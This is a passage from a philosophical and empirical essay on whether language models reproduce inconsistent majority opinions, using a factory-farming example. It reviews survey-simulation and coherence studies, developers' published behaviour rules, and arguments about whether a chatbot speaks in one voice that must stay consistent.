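In large groups, even small differences in opinion can determine whether majority views conflict. As the number of judges grows, a conflict becomes certain if more than half tend to accept each condition but fewer than half tend to accept both. If any of these tendencies is reversed, the chance of conflict falls to zero. Luck therefore has little effect in a country of millions. The three farming camps meet the requirements for a conflict, so almost any large sample of them would produce inconsistent majority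 opinions.

List also proves that a large panel can contradict itself even when its judges are fairly good at finding the truth. If there was a contract and a breach, the panel is practically certain to do so when each judge's chance of being right about each is above 50% and below about 71% (the square root of one half). Above 71% the contradiction disappears. With ten conditions instead of two, judges would have to be right about 93% of the time on each to avoid the contradiction.

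These results assume that a judge's view of one condition is independent of their view of the other. List notes that strong dependence between the two greatly reduces the risk. Political opinions often depend on one another, so knowing someone's position on one issue can help us guess their position on another.

The extreme case, where opinions all line up on one dimension, shows why this helps. Suppose we can stand people in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority every time, so the majority is consistent if that person is. If the members of Camp C rejected q as well as p, we could arrange the farming population in the order A, B, C. The middle person would belong to Camp B, and the majority would hold Camp B's view. With the camps as they are, no order works. Camp C is alone in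 its answer on p, Camp B on q and Camp A on r, so all three would have to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends.

List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which fewer than 6% of sampled voters supported the combination of results that won on three environmental proposals. The results were consistent, because a state can pass two proposals and reject a third. But a separate vote on whether to adopt that combination would presumably have failed.

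In *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) simulated groups of 51 experts who voted on 20 propositions connected by arguments. Every expert was consistent and accepted all the arguments. In one set of simulations they varied diversity, meaning the chance that two experts picked at random belong to different clusters of opinion. In another they varied polarisation, which is highest when a group splits into two camps that disagree about everything.

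| Score (0 to 1) | Groups with consistent majorities, by diversity | Groups with consistent majorities, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

The risk of inconsistency rises steadily with diversity but not with polarisation. A group split into two hostile blocs is fairly safe, because the larger bloc decides most questions and its own views are consistent. But moderately polarised groups did about as badly as the most diverse ones, so only extreme polarisation protects a group. Giving the experts more arguments did not reliably help, and very diverse groups did worse with them.

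These percentages are not forecasts for real groups, because Kopecky and Betz deliberately built groups across the whole range of diversity and used 20 connected propositions, which offer far more opportunities for contradiction than three. But a language model learns from text by a very large and varied group of people, and the results suggest that inconsistent majorities are a concern for groups like that.

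### An experiment with simulated authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether a model trained on the writing of consistent authors would contradict itself. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, who wrote in a very simple artificial language. We can think of the authors as ranking tennis players by height. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the 200 players and wrote short arguments based on it, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 1 is taller than player 9, so player 2 is taller than player 9".

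Each society produced 101,000 texts, and Betz and Richardson trained a small T5 language model from scratch on each collection, so each model learned only from what its society's authors had written. They measured a model's belief by masking the comparison in a sentence about two players and recording the probability the model gave to "taller" rather than "shorter". They compared this probability with the share of the society's authors who thought the first player was taller.

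The models' confidence was close to their authors' shares when most authors had expressed a view on the comparison, and further away when many had not. Some models violated as many as one in five of the transitivity constraints, which require that if player 1 is taller than player 2 and player 2 is taller than player 3, then player 1 is taller than player 3. Models tended to violate more constraints when their authors' shares did too, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that aggregation caused the contradictions, "for lack of an alternative explanation". The correlation is good evidence that aggregation was involved, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models. Most models were also more confident than their authors' shares warranted, which may explain some of the rest.

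Betz and Richardson's test for contradictions is stricter than probability theory. For example, these three claims cannot all be true: player 1 is taller than player 2, player 2 is taller than player 3, and player 3 is taller than player 1. Betz and Richardson use fuzzy logic, which deals in degrees of truth, and they count a violation if the two lowest of the three degrees of belief add up to more than 1. Probability theory requires only that all three add up to between 1 and 2 (at least 1 because the claims can't all be false either). Their example of a violation is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2, so probability theory allows them. A society's authors would accept the claims in these proportions if 50% rejected only the first claim, 30% only the second and 20% only the third.

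A model could therefore copy the shares of consistent authors perfectly, have probabilities that are jointly possible, and still fail the test. The test flags every case in which all three claims have majority support, because the two lowest figures then add up to more than 1. It also flags some cases in which only two do, such as 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7. So the rate of violations does not measure how often a model's probabilities were impossible, or exactly how often its yes-or-no answers would have conflicted.

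Some of the violations may come from comparisons that authors couldn't express, rather than from disagreement. In half of the designs, authors could compare only players who were close together in their ranking. Such an author might write that player 1 is taller than player 2 and that player 2 is taller than player 3, but never compare players 1 and 3. Betz and Richardson count a comparison that an author can't express as half a vote each way, so these three comparisons would score 1, 1 and 0.5. Those scores are impossible even as probabilities, although they come from a single consistent author. Betz and Richardson do report more incoherence when authors left conclusions unstated. Ordinary text could have a similar effect, since people who argue for p and q often leave their readers to infer r.

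Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own output. At each of 600 steps, a model wrote arguments from claims it rated likely, and the researchers trained it on the texts it had scored highest. In societies of 15 authors with diverse opinions and limited comparisons, this cut violations from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on those authors' texts brought no comparable improvement. The method seems to work because the models sometimes wrote a conclusion they had rated unlikely, and training on it raised the probability they gave it.

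This may make a model a better advisor, but the experiment included no facts about the players' real heights, so we can't tell whether the revised beliefs were more accurate. The models that were initially most incoherent also moved furthest from their original beliefs, which roughly reflected what the people who wrote their training text thought. Self-training of this kind would therefore probably make a model worse as a poll.

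Betz and Richardson say it is an open question whether contradictions in models trained on ordinary language have the same cause. One of their examples gives a reason to doubt that they do. XLM-RoBERTa, a model from 2019, judged that Warsaw is north of Berlin, Berlin is north of Paris, and Paris is north of Warsaw. Paris is well to the south of Warsaw, and most people who write about the two cities are unlikely to think otherwise.

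### Do models give the majority's answer?

To reproduce an inconsistent majority, a model only has to be on the same side of 50% as the population on each question; it doesn't have to match the exact share. Recent studies suggest that models often get even the side wrong.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared six models with Korean national surveys on eight policy questions. They gave the models 640 personas, descriptions of imaginary Koreans of different ages, regions and levels of education. The share of personas giving each answer differed from the share in the surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the main model, GPT-6-sol, answered without a persona, the average gap was 41 points, and its usual answer matched the human majority on only four of the eight questions. Three of the four mismatches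 involved slim majorities. On the fourth, about climate strategy, 70% of Koreans favoured a position that the model chose 1% of the time.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, had somewhat better results with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer. On six questions from American surveys, its errors ranged from about 2 to 23.5 percentage points, and its figure was on the same side of 50% as the survey result for five of them. The exception was a question about whether men and women are similar when it comes to parenting. About a third of respondents thought they were, but Jev's figure was 57%.

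The two studies used different models, countries, questions and tasks, so we can't compare them directly. Wu and Xiao told Jev to predict what a respondent had said, whether or not it was the best answer, while GPT-6-sol without a persona had to choose a position. A model may be able to predict what most people think and still choose a different position, particularly since training after the initial phase tends to narrow its answers. If so, models are more likely to reproduce majority opinion when asked to report it than when asked to choose a position.

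In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tried eight ways of getting multiple-choice answers from ten models and found significant differences in how well the answers matched those of real people. A model might therefore agree with the majority on p under one method and disagree under another.

### Which answers go together

A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer and still misrepresent the individuals. Suppose a program simulates the farming population by drawing each person's answers to p, q and r separately, using the right share for each. About 29% of its simulated people would accept p and q and reject r (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6), although nobody in the three camps holds that combination. The majority answers would still be right, but anyone who looked at the simulated individuals would wrongly attribute the majority's inconsistency to inconsistency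 in many of its members.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that matching a group's answers to single questions more closely does not guarantee matching how those answers combine. They had a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One method described the group in the prompt. The other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model further trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. OpinionGPT came closer to the real shares of answers for most groups. The researchers then examined which questions' answers rise and fall together from group to group, and compared this pattern with the one in the real survey. The correlation with the real pattern was 0.16 for prompting and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves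 of the real survey.

Those figures come from the average answers of ten groups, so they don't directly measure which answers the same person gives. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) does, using a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers. Its own method trains one model on single questions, to learn the share of people who give each answer, and another on complete questionnaires, to learn which answers go together. The second model then generates complete questionnaires, and the method selects among them so that the shares match those of the first model. It never edits an individual answer, so each simulated person keeps a realistic combination of answers.

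This table gives the results for one of their two base models on the European survey, in countries that were not part of the training. An error of zero would mean a perfect match:

| Method | Error on single questions | Error on combinations of related answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training on surveys | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Training on single questions | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Training on questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 |
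| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The combined method needs complete questionnaires from real people, but not necessarily very many. In a separate test with 1,000 training respondents, its error on combinations of answers was about half that of training on single questions. However, the related questions in these surveys measure the same value or attitude in different ways, and people can answer them in any combination without contradicting themselves. Better accuracy on them is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a simulated person would avoid accepting p and q while rejecting r.

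Jev was less accurate on combinations of answers. In one American survey, 28% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, but the figure was 16% in the population Wu and Xiao built from the model's probabilities. The separate shares did little to narrow down the combined figure, since they were consistent with anything from 0 to about 41%. Asking about the car loan before the credit-card debt also changed the answers of 8.8% of the simulated population, and in a case about race relations the figure was 11.9%. If Jev's probabilities had described a single population, the order of the questions would have made no difference.

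Models can also exaggerate how closely answers are connected. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that models link attitudes and behaviour more tightly than they are linked in human data. Jang and colleagues found that two personas of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. This exaggeration could hide a majority inconsistency, since the conflict in the farming case disappears once most people accept both p and q.

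### Contradictions with other causes

None of these survey studies includes questions about a set of propositions that cannot all be true. Studies that look for contradictions find many, but most are of kinds that aggregation would not explain.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small models moral dilemmas, such as whether to lie to prevent harm. They asked about each dilemma in three ways, always within the same school of moral philosophy, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for conflicts. Up to 78% of the pairs of answers they compared were contradictory. The underlying situation stayed the same, so the wording probably made the difference. However, some versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so a few of the changes in the answers may have been reasonable.

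The study closest to the farming example is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compares models' answers to 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide with how they would vote in actual referendums. It found that the models were progressive on the policy questions but centrist in the referendums. A model that reproduced an inconsistent majority could show this pattern, accepting popular principles and rejecting what follows from them. But there may be no contradiction, because a person can support a policy in general and vote against a particular law that is badly drafted.

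Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another. They asked models to forecast events based on stock returns and calculated how much money someone could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. The forecasts were less coherent when the events had richer logical connections, as we would expect if a model treats each question separately. But irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. Such details don't change what most people believe, so aggregating people's opinions can't be the whole explanation.

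*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a rule that connects the probability of a claim to its probability in each of several possible circumstances. The most persistent violations occurred on particular questions, however long the model reasoned, and were a sign that its answers were wrong. Inherited majority opinions would produce recurring contradictions on particular questions, but so would gaps in a model's knowledge, which seem the more natural explanation when the questions have correct answers.

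### What would identify aggregation

To find out whether a current model contradicts itself because majority opinions contradict each other, researchers would need several sets of linked questions that the same people have answered. The majorities should conflict in some sets and be consistent in others with the same logical structure. If conflicting majorities are the cause, the model should contradict itself mainly on the sets that have them. If the cause is wording or carelessness, it should contradict itself about equally on both kinds of set. The researchers would also have to ask the model each question in many ways and in separate conversations, and see which contradictions remain.

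The model's probabilities would provide another clue. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a way to check whether any single set of coherent probabilities fits all the figures a model gives, even when the correct answers are unknown. A model that averaged consistent people's opinions with stable weights would pass this check, even if its yes-or-no answers conflicted. If a model failed, its inconsistency would have to come from something other than averaging consistent opinions, or from weights that changed from question to question. Small failures shouldn't count for much, because *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that no more than 0.21% of the pairs of claims it tested were exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments usually made the rest coherent.

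Researchers could also check whether a model's contradictions break down into several consistent points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for preferences. Models sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the paper explains these cycles as a mixture of several rankings, each consistent on its own. To do the same for judgments, researchers could ask about p, q and r together in one conversation, and repeat this many times. If the model has absorbed something like the views of the three farming camps, most conversations should produce consistent answers, even though the most common answers to the three questions conflict. This still wouldn't show that the points of view came from real groups of people.

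In later training, developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers according to what human raters preferred. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the majority preferences of three raters can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent, and that no reward model can represent such a cycle, because scores put answers in a single order. Training with a reward model might remove cycles among answers to the same question. It would not remove the inconsistency between the majority views on p, q and r, because a reward model can score "yes" higher on the first two and "no" higher on the third without any cycle.

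The most convincing test would change a model's training texts, as Betz and Richardson did with their artificial language. Researchers could train copies of a current model on texts by consistent authors from the three farming camps, varying only the size of the camps. If the model aggregates the authors' opinions, it should accept p and q but reject r when Camp A is 40% and the others are 30% each. It should accept all three when Camp A is 60% and the others are 20% each. A model that worked out r from p and q would accept r in both cases, and one that contradicted itself because of the wording would probably do so whatever the size of the camps.

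## How a single voice turns reports into positions

A poll can report conflicting majorities without contradicting itself, and so can a language model if it makes clear whose opinions they are. In conversation, though, a model may answer "Factory farming is not wrong" where a poll would report "60% reject the claim that factory farming is wrong". The model's answer leaves out who holds the opinion and how many people disagree, so it reads as an endorsement rather than a report.

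Writers often state an opinion without saying who holds it, so its source is easily lost. A member of Camp B who runs a farming website will write that cheap meat is worth the suffering, without adding that only 30% of people think so. Readers can tell whose opinion it is from the name of the website. A model that has learned from such sentences can produce one in a chat window, where the user can't tell which camp it came from.

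OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own instead of attributing them to other people. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics and had another model score the responses for this and four other kinds of political bias. When bias appeared, this was among the three most common forms, along with covering one side more fully and amplifying a user's charged language. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. But most of those responses had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a model leaves out the source when somebody asks about factory farming.

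### One answer at a time

A model usually gives one answer even when it assigns some probability to several. Suppose its probabilities match the shares in the three camps, so that it gives "yes" a probability of 70% on p and q and 40% on r. If it always chooses the likeliest answer, every user who asks all three questions will hear yes to p and q and no to r.

The model could instead sample, which means choosing each answer at random in proportion to its probabilities. If users ask each question in a separate conversation, the three choices are independent, so 29.4% of users get the inconsistent trio, the same rate as among the simulated people whose answers were drawn separately. Another 44.8% get the views of Camp A, B or C. The remaining 25.8% get a combination that is also consistent but that nobody in the population holds, such as yes to p, no to q and yes to r.

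A third method is to pick one respondent at random and give that person's answer to every question. This never produces the inconsistent trio, because no respondent holds it. But each answer to each question is as likely as before. A researcher who put each question to the model thousands of times would find 70%, 70% and 40% under both kinds of sampling, and could tell them apart only by looking at which answers were given together.

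When a model samples its answers, they work as a reasonable poll for someone who sees all of them. Of 1,000 users who ask about r, about 600 will be told that factory farming is not wrong and 400 that it is. But each user sees only one answer, with no sign that it could easily have been the opposite.

### When the user can ask why

Chatbots generate each reply from the text of the conversation so far, which the user can also read. A user who has received the majority's answers can therefore write, "You told me that p and q are true. Why isn't factory farming wrong?"

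A pollster could explain the rejection of r by saying that half of the people who reject it deny q and the other half deny p. A model speaking in one voice cannot explain its own answer this way. Camp B's reason, that cheap meat is a large benefit, contradicts the model's answer on q, and Camp C's reason, that great suffering for a small benefit is sometimes acceptable, contradicts its answer on p. Nobody in the population rejects r for any other reason, so every explanation the model could have picked up from them contradicts something it has already told the user.

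The record can also prevent contradictions. Suppose the model infers from its earlier answers what sort of person is speaking, and continues as that person. After a yes to p, the speaker must belong to Camp A or Camp B. Camp A is larger, so the most likely answer to q is yes. That leaves only Camp A, and the model answers that factory farming is wrong. Another user might begin with r and be told that it is not wrong, which leaves Camps B and C. They are the same size, so the second answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and it determines the third. Both conversations are consistent, but the view of factory farming each user hears depends on the order of the questions, as it did for Ruth.

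This consistency lasts only as long as the record does. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, describe language models as stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one exchange to the next unless somebody includes the earlier text in the new prompt. If software shortens a long conversation and omits the answer on p, the model may contradict that answer with no way to detect the contradiction, though the user, who still remembers the answer, will notice.

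### Narrower answers and a steadier character

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which post-trained models gave less varied answers than people do in areas such as creative writing and coding, or leaned to one side politically.

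Such narrowing makes sampling behave more like always choosing the likeliest answer. As an illustration, suppose post-training squares the odds of each answer. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so an answer that had a 70% chance now has an 84% chance. The table shows what this does to the farming questions:

| How the model answers | Yes to p | Yes to q | No to r | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
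| Samples each question separately | 70% | 70% | 60% | 29.4% |
| Same, with the odds squared | 84% | 84% | 69% | 49% |
| Same, with the odds raised to the fourth power | 97% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Always gives the likeliest answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps to one sampled respondent | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Narrowing could also work on whole points of view. If post-training weighted each camp by the square of its size, the model would speak as Camp A about 47% of the time and as each of the others about 26% of the time, and it would still never give the inconsistent trio. With enough narrowing of this kind, it would always speak as Camp A and tell everyone that factory farming is wrong, which 60% of people deny. This kind of narrowing therefore leads to a consistent minority view, while the other kind leads to the majority's contradiction.

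Jo's own experiment compared a small Meta model's answers with people's answers to 1,506 American survey questions. The model's average distance from the survey results was 0.22, where zero would be a perfect match. The best single setting of the model's "temperature", which controls how varied its answers are, reduced the distance to 0.17. Training on some of the survey results reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. As Jo points out, temperature cannot change which answer is most likely, so it does not help a model that favours the wrong one. But he scored each question separately, and his results do not show which of the two kinds of narrowing occurred.

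A newer model can be much further from public opinion, as GPT-6-sol was on Korean climate strategy. Jang and colleagues' study does not show that post-training caused this, but a user would certainly have gotten a single view that was not the majority's.

Models may contain more information about the spread of opinion than their single answers show. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to give a percentage for each possible answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, and compared the results with the real figures in 66 countries. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.86 out of 1 on average. On a yes-or-no question, that score would mean an error of 14 percentage points, enough to turn a 60% majority against r into a minority. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a member of the country in question raised its score from 0.88 to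 0.91 for Germany and from 0.83 to 0.90 for China. The percentages models give are imperfect, but they do show that people disagree.

Post-training can also give a model a stable character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and compares the good values it hopes they will have with a person's. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the document is part of Claude's training data, and Claude models also use it to simulate chats for further training. If this succeeds, the model answers much as a single respondent would, except that the respondent comes from a company's description instead of a survey. Such a character need not share any majority opinion, but the steadier it is, the more reason users have to treat its answers as its own views.

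### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, records that the default rules in the February 2025 version included "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI replaced the Spec again on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The new version also includes rules for how the model uses past chats and memories, which could let a user hold it to what it said in an earlier conversation.

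Taking a side when asked could mean arguing for a position or giving a verdict. A model that writes a student an essay defending factory farming is no more committed to the essay's arguments than a barrister is to a client's. But if a user asks whether factory farming is wrong and the model gives a verdict, it endorses that verdict. A user who asks for verdicts on p, q and r can end up with the inconsistent trio.

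Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude should also generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, as "most professionals interacting with the public do". A doctor who follows this practice still has political opinions, and keeping them to herself does not turn them into reports of what other people think. The rule therefore reduces how many positions users hear, but does not change what an unattributed answer means.

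Neutrality is also hard to maintain one question at a time. Where p and q together entail r, a model might treat p as a moral commonplace, q as a matter of fact, and r as contested. It would endorse p and q, and explain that people disagree about r. These three statements are consistent, but they are not neutral, because endorsing p and q commits the model to r. To be neutral on r, the model would also have to avoid endorsing at least one of p and q, even if neither looks controversial by itself.

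The developers do not always get the behaviour they ask for. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against developers' published rules. Anthropic's models did best overall, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%, although OpenAI's tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes how Anthropic has since tried to make Claude more even-handed, using standing instructions and training that rewards neutral answers. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

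Even a model that followed OpenAI's Model Spec perfectly would sometimes have to state its own opinions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section under which GPT should flag when it disagrees with decisions people have made. It could not do this if it only reported other people's opinions.

### From one voice to consistency

These mechanisms suggest an argument for requiring a model to be consistent even if it never acts:

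1. A model that answers p, q and r without attribution speaks in one voice.
2. Whatever speaks in one voice invites personification.
3. Whatever it is appropriate to personify must be consistent in what it presents as its own view.
4. So the model's answers on p, q and r must be consistent.

The first premise is true of some models some of the time, depending on how often they drop the source. The second is partly a claim about users. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. So people hear a political stance in a model's answers, but they may not take it to be the model's own, since people also call newspapers and polls slanted. A direct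 test would show some people the answers "yes, yes, no" from a chatbot, show others the same answers with the survey figures, and ask both groups whether the chatbot had contradicted itself.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because something can invite personification without deserving it, as when people shout at their satnavs. The argument needs another premise to connect the two, and it helps to look at people who speak for others.

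A newsreader reads every item in the same voice. But if she reports that a bishop has condemned factory farming and a minister has defended it, she attributes each opinion to the person who holds it, so she isn't speaking in one voice in the sense that matters here. If she stated p, q and not-r as plain facts over a week, viewers could fairly complain, but they would complain to the broadcaster that wrote her script.

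A court interpreter says "I" on behalf of each witness, so she may say "I signed the contract" for one and "Nobody signed the contract" for the next. She has not contradicted herself, because everyone can see who is testifying. But someone who heard only a recording of her would think that one person had changed her story. A user of the majority-following model is in a similar position, because people divide into a different majority and minority on each question, but the user gets every answer from the same model.

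A company's spokesperson speaks for a single body. If she accepts p and q on the company's behalf but denies r, which follows from them, journalists will press her to explain, and she can't reply that different directors hold different views. She may privately reject all three statements, but the company still has to resolve the contradiction.

A single voice must be consistent when listeners can't tell whose opinions they are hearing, or when it speaks for one body. Whoever is responsible for the voice must keep it consistent, even if they aren't the speaker. For a chatbot, that would be the company that trains and runs it.

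### Pettit's test of a voice

Pettit (2023) holds that whoever speaks for a group settles what the group believes, whereas an interpreter can't settle what a witness believes. His simplest case comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a group whose members agree to be guided by one person speaking for all of them. A model that mirrors public opinion has no such authority and only reports what people think. If it answers that factory farming is not wrong, and a better survey finds that most people think it is, the model was mistaken about the public's view, which its answer did nothing to settle.

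Pettit contrasts the ready-made voice of the majority with the voice that a group constructs when it resolves its contradictions. A developer who trained a model to avoid the contradiction would also be constructing a voice. There are seven consistent ways to answer p, q and r, and the developer would have to favour at least one of them. The public did not make that choice, so the model could no longer be described as only reporting what people think.

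The last part of Pettit's account concerns commitment. Someone who avows a belief gives up the excuse that she misread her own mind, and someone who makes a pledge also gives up the excuse that she has since changed her mind. Pettit holds that a group can pledge its intentions but not its beliefs, because it can't rule out that new evidence will change them.

Advice about factory farming therefore calls for avowal at most. Within one conversation, a model can do much of what avowal involves, since it can defend p when the user quotes it or admit that it was wrong. Across conversations, it could not convincingly say that it had changed its mind, because it may have received no new evidence between a yes on Monday and a no on Tuesday, and the difference may be due only to chance.

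Pettit also thinks agents can commit themselves by keeping quiet. If everybody expects speakers to be truthful, for example, a speaker who does not reject the expectation counts as having accepted it. This supplies the missing premise. If users generally take unattributed answers to be the speaker's own view, and the company knows this and lets them, it has accepted that role for its model. Users may then infer answers they never heard. Pettit observes that if a group endorses p and "if p, then q", we expect it to accept q as well. A user who treats a chatbot this way will take its answers on p and q as a verdict against factory farming, and may never ask about r.

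However, in Pettit's account, commitment depends on agency, which requires a system to pursue goals across changing circumstances. A model that only answers questions might have no goals, in which case his account gives no reason to treat it as a person. The argument can still hold if someone can be answerable for statements that don't come from an agent. For example, the unsigned encyclopaedia has no goals, but its editors are still responsible to readers for correcting contradictions between its articles.

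### Who authorised the voice?

The members of the three camps never agreed to let a model speak for them. Its statements may therefore express nobody's position, in which case there is nobody to accuse of inconsistency.

This is a good reason to deny that the public is answerable for what the model says, but it doesn't excuse everyone else. Suppose a man phones a bank's customers and pretends to speak for the bank. He tells them on Monday that their savings are safe and on Tuesday that they must move them. The man has contradicted himself, but the bank hasn't, because it never authorised him. Customers who relied on him could rightly object to the contradiction as well as to the fraud.

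A chatbot does have authorisation of a kind to speak, but it comes from the developer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains the models, while other developers direct their own applications within those boundaries and users direct the model's work. This arrangement authorises the model's conduct, but it is less clear that it authorises any particular opinion. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, since this would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI would presumably also deny that a model's verdict on factory farming is the company's own. That denial is reasonable, but like the advisory panel's disclaimer on the last page of its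 report, it does little good if users still hear a single speaker with a view.

The demand for consistency applies only to the answers a model gives when nobody has told it which side to take. A vegetarian charity and a meat producers' association could each build a chatbot on the same model and instruct it to argue their case. Nobody should expect the two chatbots to agree, just as nobody expects it of two clients of the same advertising agency.

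### One speaker or many draws?

Perrier and Bennett would question whether there is a speaker at all. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, recognisable again later and free of contradictory properties. Language models struggle to meet these conditions because they keep no memory of their own, choose words partly at random and can change their answers after a slight change of wording. Adding the earlier conversation to the prompt only carries text forward. On this view, a model that gives both answers on r breaks no rule that applies to it. Its contradictions are evidence that the user was wrong to treat it as one speaker, and they give her no cause to complain.

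But the user can't see that the answers are drawn at random. If a company presents them in a voice that sounds like one person's, she can complain that the company misled her, whether or not there is a speaker behind the voice. This complaint is narrower than the argument's conclusion, because the company could answer it by telling users that the answers are draws from a range of opinions, without making the answers consistent.

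Companies also have some control over whether a chatbot is a single speaker. A group of people becomes one only when its members set up some way of checking what they say in its name. Perrier and Bennett note that corporations owe their stable identity to institutions such as the law. Training, saved conversations and a company that corrects its model's mistakes might give a chatbot similar stability. Perrier and Bennett doubt that these remove the underlying instability, and they want developers to measure how much remains. If being a single speaker is a matter of degree, the demand for consistency is strongest within a conversation, where the model has its earlier answers to work from. It is weaker between conversations with different users, where only the company can notice a conflict.

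## Ways an advisor can answer when majorities conflict

A company that doesn't want its chatbot to answer yes, yes and no has several alternatives. This table shows what a user would hear about p, q and r from advisors built in six different ways, if public opinion divides into the three farming camps:

| How the advisor answers | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports shares | 70% accept it | 70% accept it | 40% accept it |
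| Sets out the range of views | Camps A and B accept it | Camps A and C accept it | Only Camp A accepts it |
| Speaks for a named group (here Camp B) | yes | no | no |
| Answers only where more than two thirds agree | yes | yes | no answer |
| Points out the conflict | most accept it | most accept it | most reject it, though it follows from p and q |
| Adopts a repaired position (here Camp A's) | yes | yes | yes |

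The first three correspond to kinds of pluralism defined by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and steerable pluralism if it can faithfully take on a perspective that somebody specifies. (The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.)

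### Reporting shares

A model can have distributional pluralism just by sampling its answers in proportion to how many people hold each view. But each user hears only one answer, so an advisor does better to state the proportions. The user then learns that many people disagree, but a shopper deciding whether to buy the meat gets very little help, because the proportions don't show who is right.

The advisor also has to choose whose opinions to report. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a general chatbot would be, and there is no obvious answer. An opinion held by 40% of people in a whole country might be held by 10% in a region that depends on factory farms.

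A model can predict a national figure correctly and still be wrong about the groups within the nation. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% favour some option and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about both groups, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. They also describe a question with three answers, chosen by 70%, 20% and 10% of people. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the population, but it leaves out an opinion that one person in ten holds.

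Even the best model in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's international study had a larger average error than this. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model's probabilities for its first word, the answers it gives when sampled and the percentages it states when asked are different measurements. A developer who has checked one can't assume the others are accurate. If the advisor reports shares, the developer needs to check the stated percentages.

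### Setting out the range of views

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The answers of all three camps on factory farming meet the second condition. An advisor that follows Overton pluralism would explain that some people think factory farming is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small benefit, others think cheap meat is a large benefit, and still others deny that causing great suffering for a small benefit is always wrong.

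The advisor has to present these as whole positions. If it listed the reasonable answers to each question separately, it would give both yes and no for p, q and r, and a user could combine those answers in eight ways. People in the population hold only three of those combinations, and the other five include the inconsistent trio.

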